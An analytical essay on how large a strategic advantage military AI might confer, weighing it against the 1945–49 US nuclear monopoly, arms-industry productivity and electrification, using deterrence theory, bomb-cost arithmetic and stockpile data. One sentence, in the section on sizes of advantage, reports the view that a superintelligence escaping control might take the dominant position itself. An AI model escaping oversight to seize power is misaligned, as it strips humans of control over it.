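# How Large a Strategic Advantage Is Military AI? Comparisons with Nuclear Weapons and Conventional Arms Production

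## The three comparisons and the ideas they rest on

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces and by the laboratories and factories that supply them. It includes software that identifies tanks in drone video, programs that help staff plan operations, and general models that help engineers design missiles. Many officials and scholars expect it to shift the balance of power, and some think a state far enough ahead could dominate the rest. The boldest of these expectations concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds them. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence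 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

A defence planner who reads that recommendation has to decide what kind of lead AI would give. It might be like the United States' nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, like having a more productive arms industry than a rival, or like electrifying first. The answer affects how much a state spends and how alarmed it is. A state whose rival has a lead like the nuclear monopoly may think desperate measures are justified, whereas a state that is late to electrify has years to catch up.

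### The bomb, the arms industry and electricity

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, favor the nuclear comparison. They group AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which can also be used for both peaceful work and mass destruction. They grant that AI is as general in its uses as electricity, but think that comparison plays down the danger. They think one state could suddenly upset the balance of power with a weapon that surprises the others. Superintelligence would also speed up every later military invention, so its sole owner might have the kind of advantage over other states that the Conquistadors had over the Aztecs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that a lead of mere months could be decisive,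 "even against nuclear deterrents". The first atomic bombs were not used against a state with a nuclear deterrent, because no rival had one in 1945.

In the arms-industry comparison, the advantage comes from making existing kinds of hardware far more cheaply, not from a wonder weapon. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by an order of magnitude, since so much of that cost is engineering, paperwork and other desk work. The country leading in AI would then buy radar satellites, missile interceptors and other familiar hardware in quantities that no country can afford today. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), also suspects that the main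 military effect of AGI may lie in who uses it to make a defence industry radically more efficient. But Pimpale thinks cheap hardware could weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent, while Fearon thinks even an amazing arms industry would not give a country much power to coerce North Korea.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI to electricity. Ding and Dafoe class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, can be used almost everywhere, and brings its benefits only when other technologies and habits change too. Industry got its first dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s, after factories had changed their layouts and utilities had built central power stations. Ding and Dafoe expect a similar delay before AI has its full effect on armed forces. They call this process a general-purpose military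 transformation and expect it to favour states with a strong civilian AI industry. They contrast AI with nuclear fission, whose military uses amounted to one kind of weapon, even though its strategic consequences were complicated.

The comparisons overlap more than their advocates acknowledge. Ding and Dafoe think electricity changed military power through two channels, one of which was higher industrial productivity, so Pimpale's forecast is partly the electricity comparison at ten times the speed. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on faster invention in all fields, which the atomic bomb did not provide. Much of the disagreement is therefore about pace. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes two limiting cases, one in which AI's capabilities rise gradually with the resources put in and one in which they jump, and treats the choice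 between them as open.

Even a jump in AI capability might be less visible than the bomb. American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test with paper filters that trapped radioactive dust, and some senior officials in Washington still doubted the result. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recalls this episode and points out that no such filter exists for superintelligence. A planner may have to act without knowing whether a rival has crossed the threshold to superintelligence, or whether such a threshold exists.

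### Deterrence and the second strike

Judging how much a lead is worth against a nuclear-armed state requires a few ideas from the Cold War. Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from acting by convincing them that the action would bring them too much harm or is too unlikely to succeed. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that an arsenal deters a surprise attack only if it can strike back after one, which the ability to strike first does not guarantee. When two states each have a second-strike capability against the other, the situation is called mutual assured destruction.

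States protect their second-strike weapons by hiding, hardening, moving and duplicating them. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers; Britain has only submarines; Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describe these differences and list three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy the weapons, cut the networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to stop the remaining missiles.

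A counterforce strike targets the opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. If it leaves the opponent unable to retaliate, strategists call it a disarming or "splendid" first strike. This is hard to achieve because, as Pimpale notes, a single submarine can launch hundreds of warheads. A strike that destroys most of an arsenal achieves only damage limitation, which means it reduces the harm that retaliation could do but does not eliminate it.

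A state's position can worsen well before anyone can disarm it. Suppose AI improves one side's odds of finding missile trucks from poor to fair. The other side still has its submarines, so attacking it in peacetime would still be suicidal. But in a confrontation, its commanders now have a reason to scatter the trucks early or fire the missiles before they are lost. This reduces crisis stability, the absence of strong incentives to strike first during a confrontation. Its ministers also have a reason to order more trucks, which reduces arms-race stability, the absence of strong incentives to build up forces in response to a rival. Fear can have these effects even if the new sensors work less well than expected. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified worries about a first strike could still make states quick to fire.

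### Why resolve can outweigh strength

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that nuclear weapons were new because they changed the order of events in war. Before them, a state generally had to defeat the enemy's army before it could inflict the most harm on the enemy's people. A nuclear missile can reach the people while the army is still intact, so the losing side can still ruin the winner. Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, concluded that neither side could win an all-out war because neither could protect itself.

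If neither side can win by fighting to the end, strength alone no longer settles the dispute. Fearon compares this to replacing a wrestling match with an auction. A stronger wrestler can throw an opponent who cares more about the outcome, but in the auction each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can bid higher. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but once it had nuclear weapons it no longer needed a great-power ally to deter invasion. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy makes the same point about Russia, noting that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's but the United States still has limited leverage over matters that Russia regards as vital.

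A simple formula shows where AI could affect the auction. Compared with backing down, let v be what a state gains if its rival gives way and L what it loses in a nuclear war. Let p be the probability that standing firm leads to that war. Standing firm is worth (1 − p)v − pL more than backing down, so a state should do it only while p is below v/(v + L). Factories and growth rates are not in the formula. As an invented example, suppose v is 50 and L is 100 for a small nuclear state defending its own survival. It should accept a risk of up to one third. If v is 2 and L is again 100 for a large state that would merely like a friendlier government there, its limit is about 2 per cent.

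AI would change the result by reducing L for the large state, through better counterforce weapons or better defences. To outbid its small opponent, the large state would have to bring L below 4, removing more than 96 per cent of the expected damage. If it cared ten times as much about the dispute, with v at 20, removing a little over 60 per cent would be enough. So damage limitation that falls well short of a disarming strike could matter when the attacker badly wants what is in dispute, but would hardly matter when it cares little. Real leaders don't know either number precisely, and they know their rival's values least well.

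Scholars still argue about the theory. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Gavin introduces a rereading of Jervis's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* thirty years after its publication, and still finds the role of nuclear weapons in American statecraft a "stubbornly elusive" question. But anyone who claims that AI will override nuclear deterrence needs to explain how L falls.

### Three sizes of advantage

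Claims that AI will be "decisive" conflate outcomes of very different sizes. The smallest is that the leader wins more conventional wars. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that America's nuclear arsenal did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. In such conflicts, the side with the better non-nuclear forces can generally expect to win, so an AGI power could start proxy wars with little fear. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the United States lost the AGI race while deterrence held, it could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory.

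Hendrycks and colleagues describe two larger advantages. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Their examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance and give one state control over its rivals' fate. It could come from sensors that expose submarines throughout the oceans, the ability to pinpoint every mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stops all retaliation. The prospect of such a monopoly leads them to propose deterring superintelligence projects by threat of sabotage.

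Subnuclear dominance is the least stable of these categories. Against a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector, it could mean outright conquest. Against a nuclear power, "subdue" is too strong a word. If a cyberattack shut down a state's electricity, water and banks, that state would have lost something vital, and a nuclear threat in reply would no longer be absurd. Fearon argues that a nuclear state can respond to coercion on any sufficiently important matter by creating a risk of nuclear war. If that is right, subnuclear dominance over a nuclear power doesn't extend to its vital interests and only means winning more of the disputes over lesser ones.

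The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older and widely used term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. A strategic monopoly comes close to this, but the two can differ. A state might be able to disarm one rival and still face several other nuclear powers. It might also have the means but not trust them to work. Lalwani asks 80,000 Hours listeners whether a president would believe that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Bostrom's term also covers holders other than states. Rendall and colleagues stress that a superintelligence that escaped control might take the dominant position itself.

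### AI in the weapon and AI in the laboratory

The size of the advantage also depends on where AI is used. It can be used in weapons and headquarters, for example to steer a drone or sort a commander's intelligence reports. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) describes what may be the most consequential use of this kind, which is tracking targets that survive by moving or hiding, such as aircraft carriers, satellites, leaders, submarines and many missiles. AI can also accelerate research and production, in which case the finished weapon need not contain any AI. One system may do both. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) observes that general AI could be used directly by the military or help build better specialised military AI.

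AI used as a component improves the equipment it is part of, which enemies encounter in battle and study. Bracken expects no such advantage to last long, because others copy it or devise a counter. The advantage from AI used as an accelerator, which speeds up research, has no such natural limit. If research runs at k times its old pace for T years in one country and at the old pace in another, the faster country gains (k − 1)T years of progress on the slower. Over ten years, a pace 20% above normal gives a lead of two years, and a pace ten times normal gives a lead of ninety. Pruet and colleagues illustrate the tenfold case with undersea sensing from 2030. In their example, before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines made its first deployment, detection science would have passed the point once expected fifty years after that submarine's retirement.

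Much of the gain from faster research is lost before new equipment reaches the field, however. Another article from the Modern War Institute locates the bottleneck in physical production, where even a brilliant missile design has to wait for retooled assembly lines, raw materials and skilled tradespeople. Pruet and colleagues add that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. An analyst who looks only at drones and targeting software will therefore tend to find a useful but short-lived edge, and may miss the possibility of an advantage like that of nuclear weapons. Looking only at research speed will suggest such an advantage, but may leave out the limits of production. The case for a strategic monopoly rests mostly on AI accelerating research, and it requires the resulting products to arrive before the rival can respond.

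### The order of the assessment

1. Choose a measure of advantage that works for the atomic bomb as well as for AI.
2. Estimate how far AI could cut the cost of designing and building weapons.
3. Convert better or cheaper weapons into fighting power, allowing for the time armed forces take to absorb them.
4. Work out how long the lead lasts, and what the leader could do with it in that time.
5. Ask whether the leader could find and disable a rival's nuclear forces.
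6. Ask whether cheap interceptors could stop the missiles that survive.
7. Consider what rivals would do while the lead was still forming, including a build-up or an early attack.
8. Add the risk of escalation once both sides' forces rely on AI.

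## Choosing a measure: what nuclear weapons changed between 1945 and 1950

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a weapon that overturned the balance of power, which makes it a good test for any measure of military advantage. Different measures give very different results. The first bombs were thousands of times as powerful per kilogram as any earlier explosive, but they may have been no better than TNT per dollar. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years, yet it won fairly few concessions from the Soviet Union in that time. Someone who expects AI to be "like the bomb" could be predicting any of these results.

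### Power per kilogram and power per dollar

The most dramatic figure comes from AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, part of the research group's search for technologies that suddenly outpaced their own past trends. It compares explosives by the weight of TNT needed to match them. Gunpowder matches about half its weight in TNT, and hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before the atomic bomb, matches a little under twice its weight. The highest ratio therefore doubled not quite twice between about the year 800 and 1942, or about once every six centuries. By 1945 it had reached 4,500 (Katja Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*). That increase amounts to more than eleven further doublings, which would have taken about 7,000 years at the old pace.

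AI Impacts also tried a straight-line trend and a trend that left out gunpowder, and still got more than 3,000 years. The number is so large partly because chemical explosives had barely improved in a thousand years. Low weight is useful because aircraft can't carry much, but it doesn't determine how many more factories an air force can destroy on the same budget.

AI Impacts used cost for that, in 2014 dollars. Around the end of the First World War, a pound of TNT cost 44 cents, or about $5.20 in 2014 dollars, which comes to $10,400 a ton. The price of an atomic bomb comes from an anecdote. Just before the Nagasaki mission, an admiral asked the pilot what the bomb had cost, and the pilot said about $25 million. Dividing that amount, $335 million in 2014 dollars, by the bomb's explosive power of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT gives about $16,800 a ton.

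This is the marginal cost, the cost of one more bomb once the factories exist. The factories were most of the expense. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $20 billion in 2014 dollars, and by the end of its 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll the United States had built nine bombs with a combined power of some 180,000 tons, at an average cost of $111,000 a ton. (AI Impacts also quotes a higher estimate of $26 billion for the project, which would make the average $144,000.) So explosive power from an atomic bomb cost about 1.6 times as much as from TNT at the margin, and nearly eleven times as much with the factories included.

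These numbers are rough, and AI Impacts concludes only that they show no clear gain. The TNT price is 25 years too old and covers only the explosive, not the casing and fuse, so it makes conventional bombs look too cheap. On the other hand, many of those bombs contained ammonium nitrate, which gave the same power for about $5,600 a ton. Neither side of the comparison includes the cost of aircraft. The large savings came later, with bigger yields. AI Impacts calculates about $400 a ton for a 2013 American plan to build 3,000 weapons, though some of those may be refurbished.

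Grace asked about dollars because she expected progress to come in smaller steps in the things people care about, since they search hardest for improvements there. In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015), she suggests that destruction per dollar would be a better measure than energy per dollar, and that the effect on the chance of winning a war would be better still. She didn't attempt either, since even the price of pre-war explosives had been hard to find. But she suspected that including delivery would change the result, because an atomic bomb needs one aircraft instead of the many needed to drop small bombs, and the aircraft and crews cost far more than the bombs.

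### Destruction per dollar

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey provides a rough check on Grace's suspicion. Its investigators went to Japan after the surrender, and in 1946 it estimated that matching the damage and casualties at Hiroshima with ordinary weapons would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of bombs. Nagasaki would have taken 125 B-29s and 1,200 tons. The Hiroshima bomb had the power of about 15,000 tons of TNT, so by this standard it wasted most of its energy, because a single explosion does far more than enough damage at the centre, while many small bombs spread the damage out.

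A $25 million bomb would be cheaper than 220 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) only if each sortie cost more than $114,000 in the money of the time. *Britain 1939-1945*, John Fahey's 2004 doctoral thesis on the cost of British bombing, puts the average sortie by the RAF's Bomber Command at £2,911, or about $12,000. The B-29 was bigger and more expensive, but flying it probably didn't cost ten times as much. On these figures, the first atomic bombs were an expensive way to destroy a city, even after accounting for the sorties they replaced.

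In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano got a much more favourable result by counting deaths. He took from Fahey's thesis a cost of about £5,000 for each German killed, tentatively converted this to $10,000, and assumed 100,000 deaths per atomic bomb. On these figures, one bomb was equivalent to $1 billion of conventional bombing, and two would have covered the cost of the Manhattan Project, around $2 billion at the time. Christiano thought that by 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred bombs over which to spread the development cost, they were ten times cheaper than firebombing.

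Both of Christiano's inputs need correcting, but the corrections cancel out. Fahey's figure is £5,914 per death, or nearly $24,000 at the wartime exchange rate. His 100,000 deaths per bomb is too high by the Survey's estimates, which were 60,000 to 70,000 killed at Hiroshima and about 40,000 killed or missing at Nagasaki. At 50,000 deaths per bomb, each bomb replaces about $1.2 billion of conventional bombing.

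The choice of comparison matters much more. Fahey's average covers Britain's whole air offensive against Germany, including airfields, aircraft production and crew training. In March 1945, a little over 330 B-29s firebombed Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people in one night. Even at $120,000 a sortie, ten times the British average, that raid cost about $400 per death. A $25 million atomic bomb that killed 50,000 people cost $500 per death. Per death, the bomb was therefore nearly fifty times cheaper than the British campaign average, but slightly more expensive than the deadliest conventional raid.

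Tokyo was also an unusually crowded target. *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (Alex Wellerstein, 2014) combines a population map of the city with death rates from Hiroshima to estimate what the same atomic bomb would have done there. It estimates that a bomb aimed at the centre of the fire raid would have killed between 213,000 and 344,000 people, two to four times as many as the raid did. The bomb would have destroyed about 5 square miles, a third of the 15 that burned.

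### One aircraft instead of a campaign

A commenter on Christiano's essay objected to counting dollars and tons of TNT. Conventional bombers had delivered more destructive power during the war than the atomic missions did, but it took them whole campaigns. After 1945, a single long-range bomber that got through could cripple a city. The commenter proposed measuring time per target instead of cost per unit of energy.

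Bernard Brodie had reached much the same view within a year of Hiroshima, in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946). He wrote that TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as well, but that the bomb would "concentrate the violence in terms of time". Before 1945, strategic bombing took months or years to wear a country down, which left time for the fighting in the air, on land and at sea to affect the result. If an attacker can destroy a country's cities in a day, that country may lose the war before it has mobilised.

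By the Survey's figures, an aircraft carrying an atomic bomb destroyed roughly 150 times as much area as a B-29 in the March 1945 raids. Over ten days that month, B-29s flew 1,595 sorties against four Japanese cities and destroyed 31 square miles, or about a fiftieth of a square mile per sortie. The two atomic bombs destroyed about 3 square miles each. Surprise also made the atomic bombs deadlier. At Hiroshima the authorities had sounded the all-clear because so few aircraft were approaching, and people had not taken shelter. Wellerstein calculates that the Tokyo raid killed at most 2 per cent of the city's inhabitants, while the Hiroshima bomb killed between 26 and 46 per cent.

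Time per target is the better measure, but it overstates the bomb's advantage if it is counted from take-off, because that leaves out the time needed to build each bomb. If the United States had used each of its first nine bombs on a Japanese city, at 3 square miles apiece they would have destroyed 27 square miles. That is less than the B-29s burned in those ten days of March, and the ninth bomb wasn't ready until 1946. The early atomic arsenal could destroy a few targets extremely fast, but then more bombs had to be built. The same could be true of an AI-designed weapon that works very well but exists in only a dozen copies.

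### Four years alone with the bomb

Christiano also made a tentative claim about control, and asked people who knew the history better to correct it. As he understood the history, nuclear weapons took about four years to build and another four to far surpass conventional explosives. He therefore thought a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be a decisive strategic advantage, but guessed that a two-year lead would not. He thought any other technology would need a longer lead.

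The American nuclear monopoly was close to an experiment in whether a new weapon lets one country dominate the world. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later. The United States did not dominate the world in between, so either the bomb wasn't enough or the Americans chose not to use it that way.

The arsenal was certainly small. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives a count for every year of the monopoly. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of historical statistics, gives higher counts throughout but shows much the same trend.

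| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Combined power, millions of tons of TNT | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

For comparison, the U.S. stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's fact sheet *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021).

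The official stockpile figures support part of Christiano's guess. If the Soviet test had come after two years, in mid-1947, the United States would have had about a dozen bombs. Between 1947 and 1949 the stockpile doubled roughly every six and a half months, so the monopoly gained most of its military value in its last year.

The potential effect of these bombs can be compared with the bombing of the Second World War by converting them into tons of ordinary bombs. If one atomic bomb was equivalent to 2,100 tons, as at Hiroshima, the 50 bombs of 1948 were equivalent to 105,000 tons, almost exactly what American aircraft had dropped on 66 Japanese cities. The 170 bombs of 1949 were equivalent to about 357,000 tons, roughly a quarter of the tonnage that fell inside Germany. The later bombs were somewhat more powerful, which would raise these figures a little, but the conversion also assumes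 that every bomb reaches its target.

In the late 1940s the United States could deliver atomic bombs only slowly and in small numbers, and few people who knew the force would have expected it to destroy a country in an afternoon. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* (Avey 2019) reports that until mid-1948 the country had only about thirty to thirty-five bombers able to carry atomic weapons. Jacob Battle counts just 22 available in 1947, when a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the bombs. The B-29s needed bases abroad because they could not reach the Soviet Union from the United States. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and in mid-1948 all the assembly teams together could ready two a day. At that rate, preparing the year's 50 bombs would have taken 25 days.

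When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the force that would have flown these missions, in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack. Avey, citing the historian Edward Kaplan, says that no crew hit the target. Over 303 practice runs, half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet away, too far for a Hiroshima-sized explosion to destroy the target. Nobody was shooting at the crews during these runs, and in a real attack they would have had no fighter escorts. Several of Christiano's commenters doubted that slow propeller bombers could have got past the new jet fighters. Brodie was less impressed by air defence. He thought the war had shown that even an inferior air force could usually get through if it accepted heavy losses. With only thirty suitable bombers, however, the US air force could have accepted such losses only once or twice.

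American planners also had little detailed information about where to aim. One commenter points out that the Soviet bomb programme was scattered over secret sites, which the United States would have had to find before it could destroy them. Planners did not know how long the American lead would last either, and some expected the Soviets to need ten or twenty years to build a bomb. This matters a good deal for Christiano's claim, because a government that thinks it has fifteen years will not take the risks it might take if it knew it had four. The size of the American arsenal was also secret, and Avey notes that few American officials knew how many bombs there were.

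In the meantime, the Red Army served as the Soviet Union's own deterrent. In Avey's account, it had some 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising. The Western powers could muster about ten in Europe. An American policy paper of November 1948 estimated that the Soviets could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. American war plans therefore began with a retreat. A slow atomic air campaign would follow while the United States raised the armies it would need to win, since the planners did not expect the bombs alone to defeat the Soviet Union.

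### Would more ruthless leaders have won?

In the same discussion, a defender of Christiano's claim argues that all of this proves little, because it describes the force that the United States chose to build in peacetime. In this view, if the Americans had decided in 1945 to exploit their monopoly, they would have kept wartime production going, maintained their bombs properly and fought for control of the air before bombing. They would have needed only to make the Soviet Union surrender, not to destroy it, and a dozen bombs on the capital and the main centres of war production might have been enough.

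Japan's surrender makes this look optimistic. Japan surrendered after losing its merchant fleet and most of its imports, and after bombing had destroyed some 40 per cent of the built-up area of 66 cities. The Soviet Union had survived a German invasion that reached the outskirts of Moscow, and it could have responded to a dozen bombs by occupying Paris. But the defender is right that peacetime numbers understate what was possible. The stockpile grew from 13 to 170 bombs in two years without a war, and an effort on that scale starting in 1945 might have produced a formidable arsenal by 1947.

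Even after winning, the United States would have had to stop every other country, including its allies, from building a bomb in order to keep its monopoly. A sceptic in the same thread doubts that American intelligence could have done this and cites Israel. By the commenter's account, Israel had built a bomb in 1966, yet in 1968 the CIA was still saying that it might start a programme. The defender replies that inspectors backed by a nuclear monopoly would have had far more access than the CIA did. That is plausible, but such a system would be something like a world government, which the United States would have had to run indefinitely.

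Some prominent people did want to use the advantage while it lasted. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, attributes to Winston Churchill, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others the view that if Hitler's Germany had deserved a preventive war, so did Stalin's Soviet Union, and that it should be fought before Stalin had the bomb. Russell hoped that threatening war would be enough to make the Soviets accept international control of atomic weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, said more bluntly in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

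By June 1950 the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly, but it had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to carry them. Von Neumann was therefore recommending a much more capable attack than the country could have made during most of the monopoly. Although his advocacy is good evidence that a brilliant strategist thought a first strike could work in 1950, it is weak evidence that one would have given the United States control in 1947.

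The Pentagon study gives several reasons why Washington never took this advice. One was the diplomat George Kennan's judgement that Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler, so war might never come. The most important, according to the study, was probably a strong American moral aversion to starting wars. This aversion did not extend to using the bomb once a war had begun. In September 1948 President Truman approved a policy that the country must be ready to use atomic weapons, and told the defense secretary that he prayed he would never have to make that decision but would make it if necessary.

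So restraint and weakness both held the United States back, and the record doesn't show clearly how much each mattered. The war plans are the best evidence of weakness, because the planners assumed that America would use every bomb it had and still expected a long struggle. That counts against Christiano's claim for a four-year lead like the one the United States had. The claim is more plausible for a longer lead. By 1953 the American stockpile had reached 1,169 weapons, and if the Soviet Union had still had none, it could probably have refused very few American demands.

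Another commenter attacked the claim from the opposite side, arguing that four years' progress in fighter aircraft, tanks or code-breaking, if given to one side, would also have decided the Second World War, so four years' progress in nuclear weapons was not special. This is a fair point about a war already under way, when each side is fighting with thousands of the weapons in question, but it is less convincing for a country at peace, which would have to replace its whole tank fleet to get the benefit. Still, it is a useful warning against treating the bomb as the only technology in which a few years' lead could be decisive.

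### What the monopoly obtained

Even if the United States could not have conquered the Soviet Union, it might have got its way in disputes. The largest test came on 24 June 1948, when the Soviets cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, a city well inside their occupation zone. They had no bomb yet, but their programme was advancing quickly, so it would have been safer to wait until they could retaliate in kind. Avey thinks they acted then because their position in Germany was getting worse as the Western powers went ahead with economic reform in their own zones.

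The Americans and British responded by supplying the city from the air. Sebastian Cox, writing in an RAF journal, says the Soviets expected the airlift to fail, and when it didn't they could stop it only by an act of war. They had the troops to take the city quickly but gave up the blockade instead. The monopoly therefore failed to prevent the challenge but may have helped keep it small. Avey argues that it did, saying Soviet leaders privately feared an American nuclear attack while playing the bomb down in public. He admits there is little direct evidence that they considered the bomb when deciding what to do about Berlin.

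The Soviets were also careful elsewhere. In August 1945 Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan, Truman refused, and the Soviet military forbade its ships and aircraft to go near Hokkaido. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed withdrawal date in 1946 but left within about two months. Moscow demanded a say over the Turkish Straits, then dropped the demand. None of these aims was vital to the Soviet Union, and a country exhausted by war might have backed down even against a rival without nuclear weapons.

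The monopoly gained almost nothing on matters that Stalin cared about more. The Soviets installed communist governments across Eastern Europe and kept developing their own bomb. Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that when nuclear rivals clash, the side that cares more tends to prevail. The pattern here was similar, even though only one side had nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mueller later argued that nuclear weapons have mattered less than most people in the 1940s expected, and *Notes on Atomic Obsession (2009)* largely agrees with his book. The Berlin crisis fits Mueller's view fairly well.

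### Measures for an AI lead

Several of the nuclear measures carry over to AI with little change. One is cost per target, which equals w/p + F/n, where w is the cost of a weapon and its delivery, p is the chance that it destroys its target, F is the cost of development and n is the number of targets destroyed. A hypothetical missile that costs $1 million to build and fire, destroys its target a quarter of the time and has its development already paid for costs $4 million per target. Suppose AI makes possible a replacement that destroys its target as often and costs a tenth as much to build and fire, but takes $500 million to develop. The new missile costs $0.9 million per target over 1,000 targets, but $5.4 million over 100 targets, which is more than the old one. The Manhattan Project's first nine bombs were similarly expensive per target because the development cost was spread over so few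 weapons.

Output per dollar is the natural measure for the arms-industry comparison. By this measure, the tenfold cut in the cost of military hardware that Pimpale forecasts would be a bigger gain than the bomb had brought by 1946. But AI would not necessarily matter more than the bomb, because a country could buy ten times as many tanks per dollar and still be unable to threaten a rival's submarines.

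During the American monopoly, nobody had to ask what share of a rival's nuclear force could be destroyed, because the Soviet Union had none. For an AI lead over Russia or China, that share is probably the most important number, and it should be judged by how many warheads would survive. If a rival has 300 warheads and the leader can destroy 90 per cent of them, 30 are left.

Concessions are the measure closest to what a government wants from its advantage, but they are the hardest to count. An analyst has to guess what the rival would have conceded anyway, as the Soviets might have done over Iran. Concessions can also be observed only after the lead exists, so a planner has to rely on the other measures and treat the Soviet record as a caution.

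| Measure | The bomb, 1945–1950 | What to ask about an AI lead | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | From about fifty times cheaper to slightly dearer than conventional bombing, depending on the comparison | What does one destroyed launcher, ship or factory cost, including delivery, misses and development? | The answer depends on which older weapon one compares it with |
| Time per target | One mission in place of 125 to 220 bomber sorties, but only two bombs ready per day in mid-1948 | How many targets can the leader destroy in the first day, and how many in the first month? | A few fast strikes can look like a sustained capability |
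| Output per dollar | No clear gain in explosive power by 1946 | How many more missiles, drones or sensors does the same budget buy? | More hardware need not threaten what protects the rival |
| Share of the rival's nuclear force at risk | Did not apply before August 1949 | How many warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets? | A high percentage can still leave enough to destroy the attacker's cities |
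| Concessions obtained | Soviet retreats in Iran and Berlin, none over Eastern Europe or the Soviet bomb | What has the rival given up that it would otherwise have kept? | Caution may have other causes, such as exhaustion |

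## Estimating how far AI could cut the cost of weapons

How far AI could cut the cost of a weapon depends on how much of that cost comes from work that AI can make cheaper. If AI did all the design work on a $1 million missile for free, the missile would still cost $900,000 if design were a tenth of the original cost, but only $100,000 if design were nine tenths.

An analyst can do this sum for any weapon by listing its cost items. Let s be an item's share of the old cost, and f the fraction of that item that AI saves. Then:

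new cost ÷ old cost = the sum, over all items, of s × (1 − f)

The costs that AI doesn't reduce limit how much cheaper a weapon can become. If they make up a fifth of the original cost, the weapon can't become more than five times cheaper, however good the AI is. For a tenfold cut, they can make up at most a tenth.

### Pimpale's case for a tenfold cut

Pimpale forecasts a tenfold cut in aerospace manufacturing costs by the mid-2030s. The forecast assumes that AI will be able to do most of the industry's intellectual work and that this work accounts for most of the cost. It doesn't assume any progress in robotics.

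Pimpale points out that AI has improved at roughly the same rate in many fields, and that AI companies have begun to work on electrical engineering and 3D modelling. One engineer could hand most of a project to AI agents and do the jobs they can't, such as running experiments. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale calls automated hardware design more speculative. Models often make mistakes about how physical objects behave. Pimpale attributes this to training data, because people rarely write about everyday physical reasoning, and predicts that AI companies will commission the missing data once the skill is worth paying for.

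Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and most of that pays for engineers and analysis. Administration, which includes finance, contracts and legal compliance, takes 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is "cost of revenues", the cost of producing what the companies sell. It covers welders and launch crews, the engineers who oversee manufacturing and quality, and purchased materials and parts.

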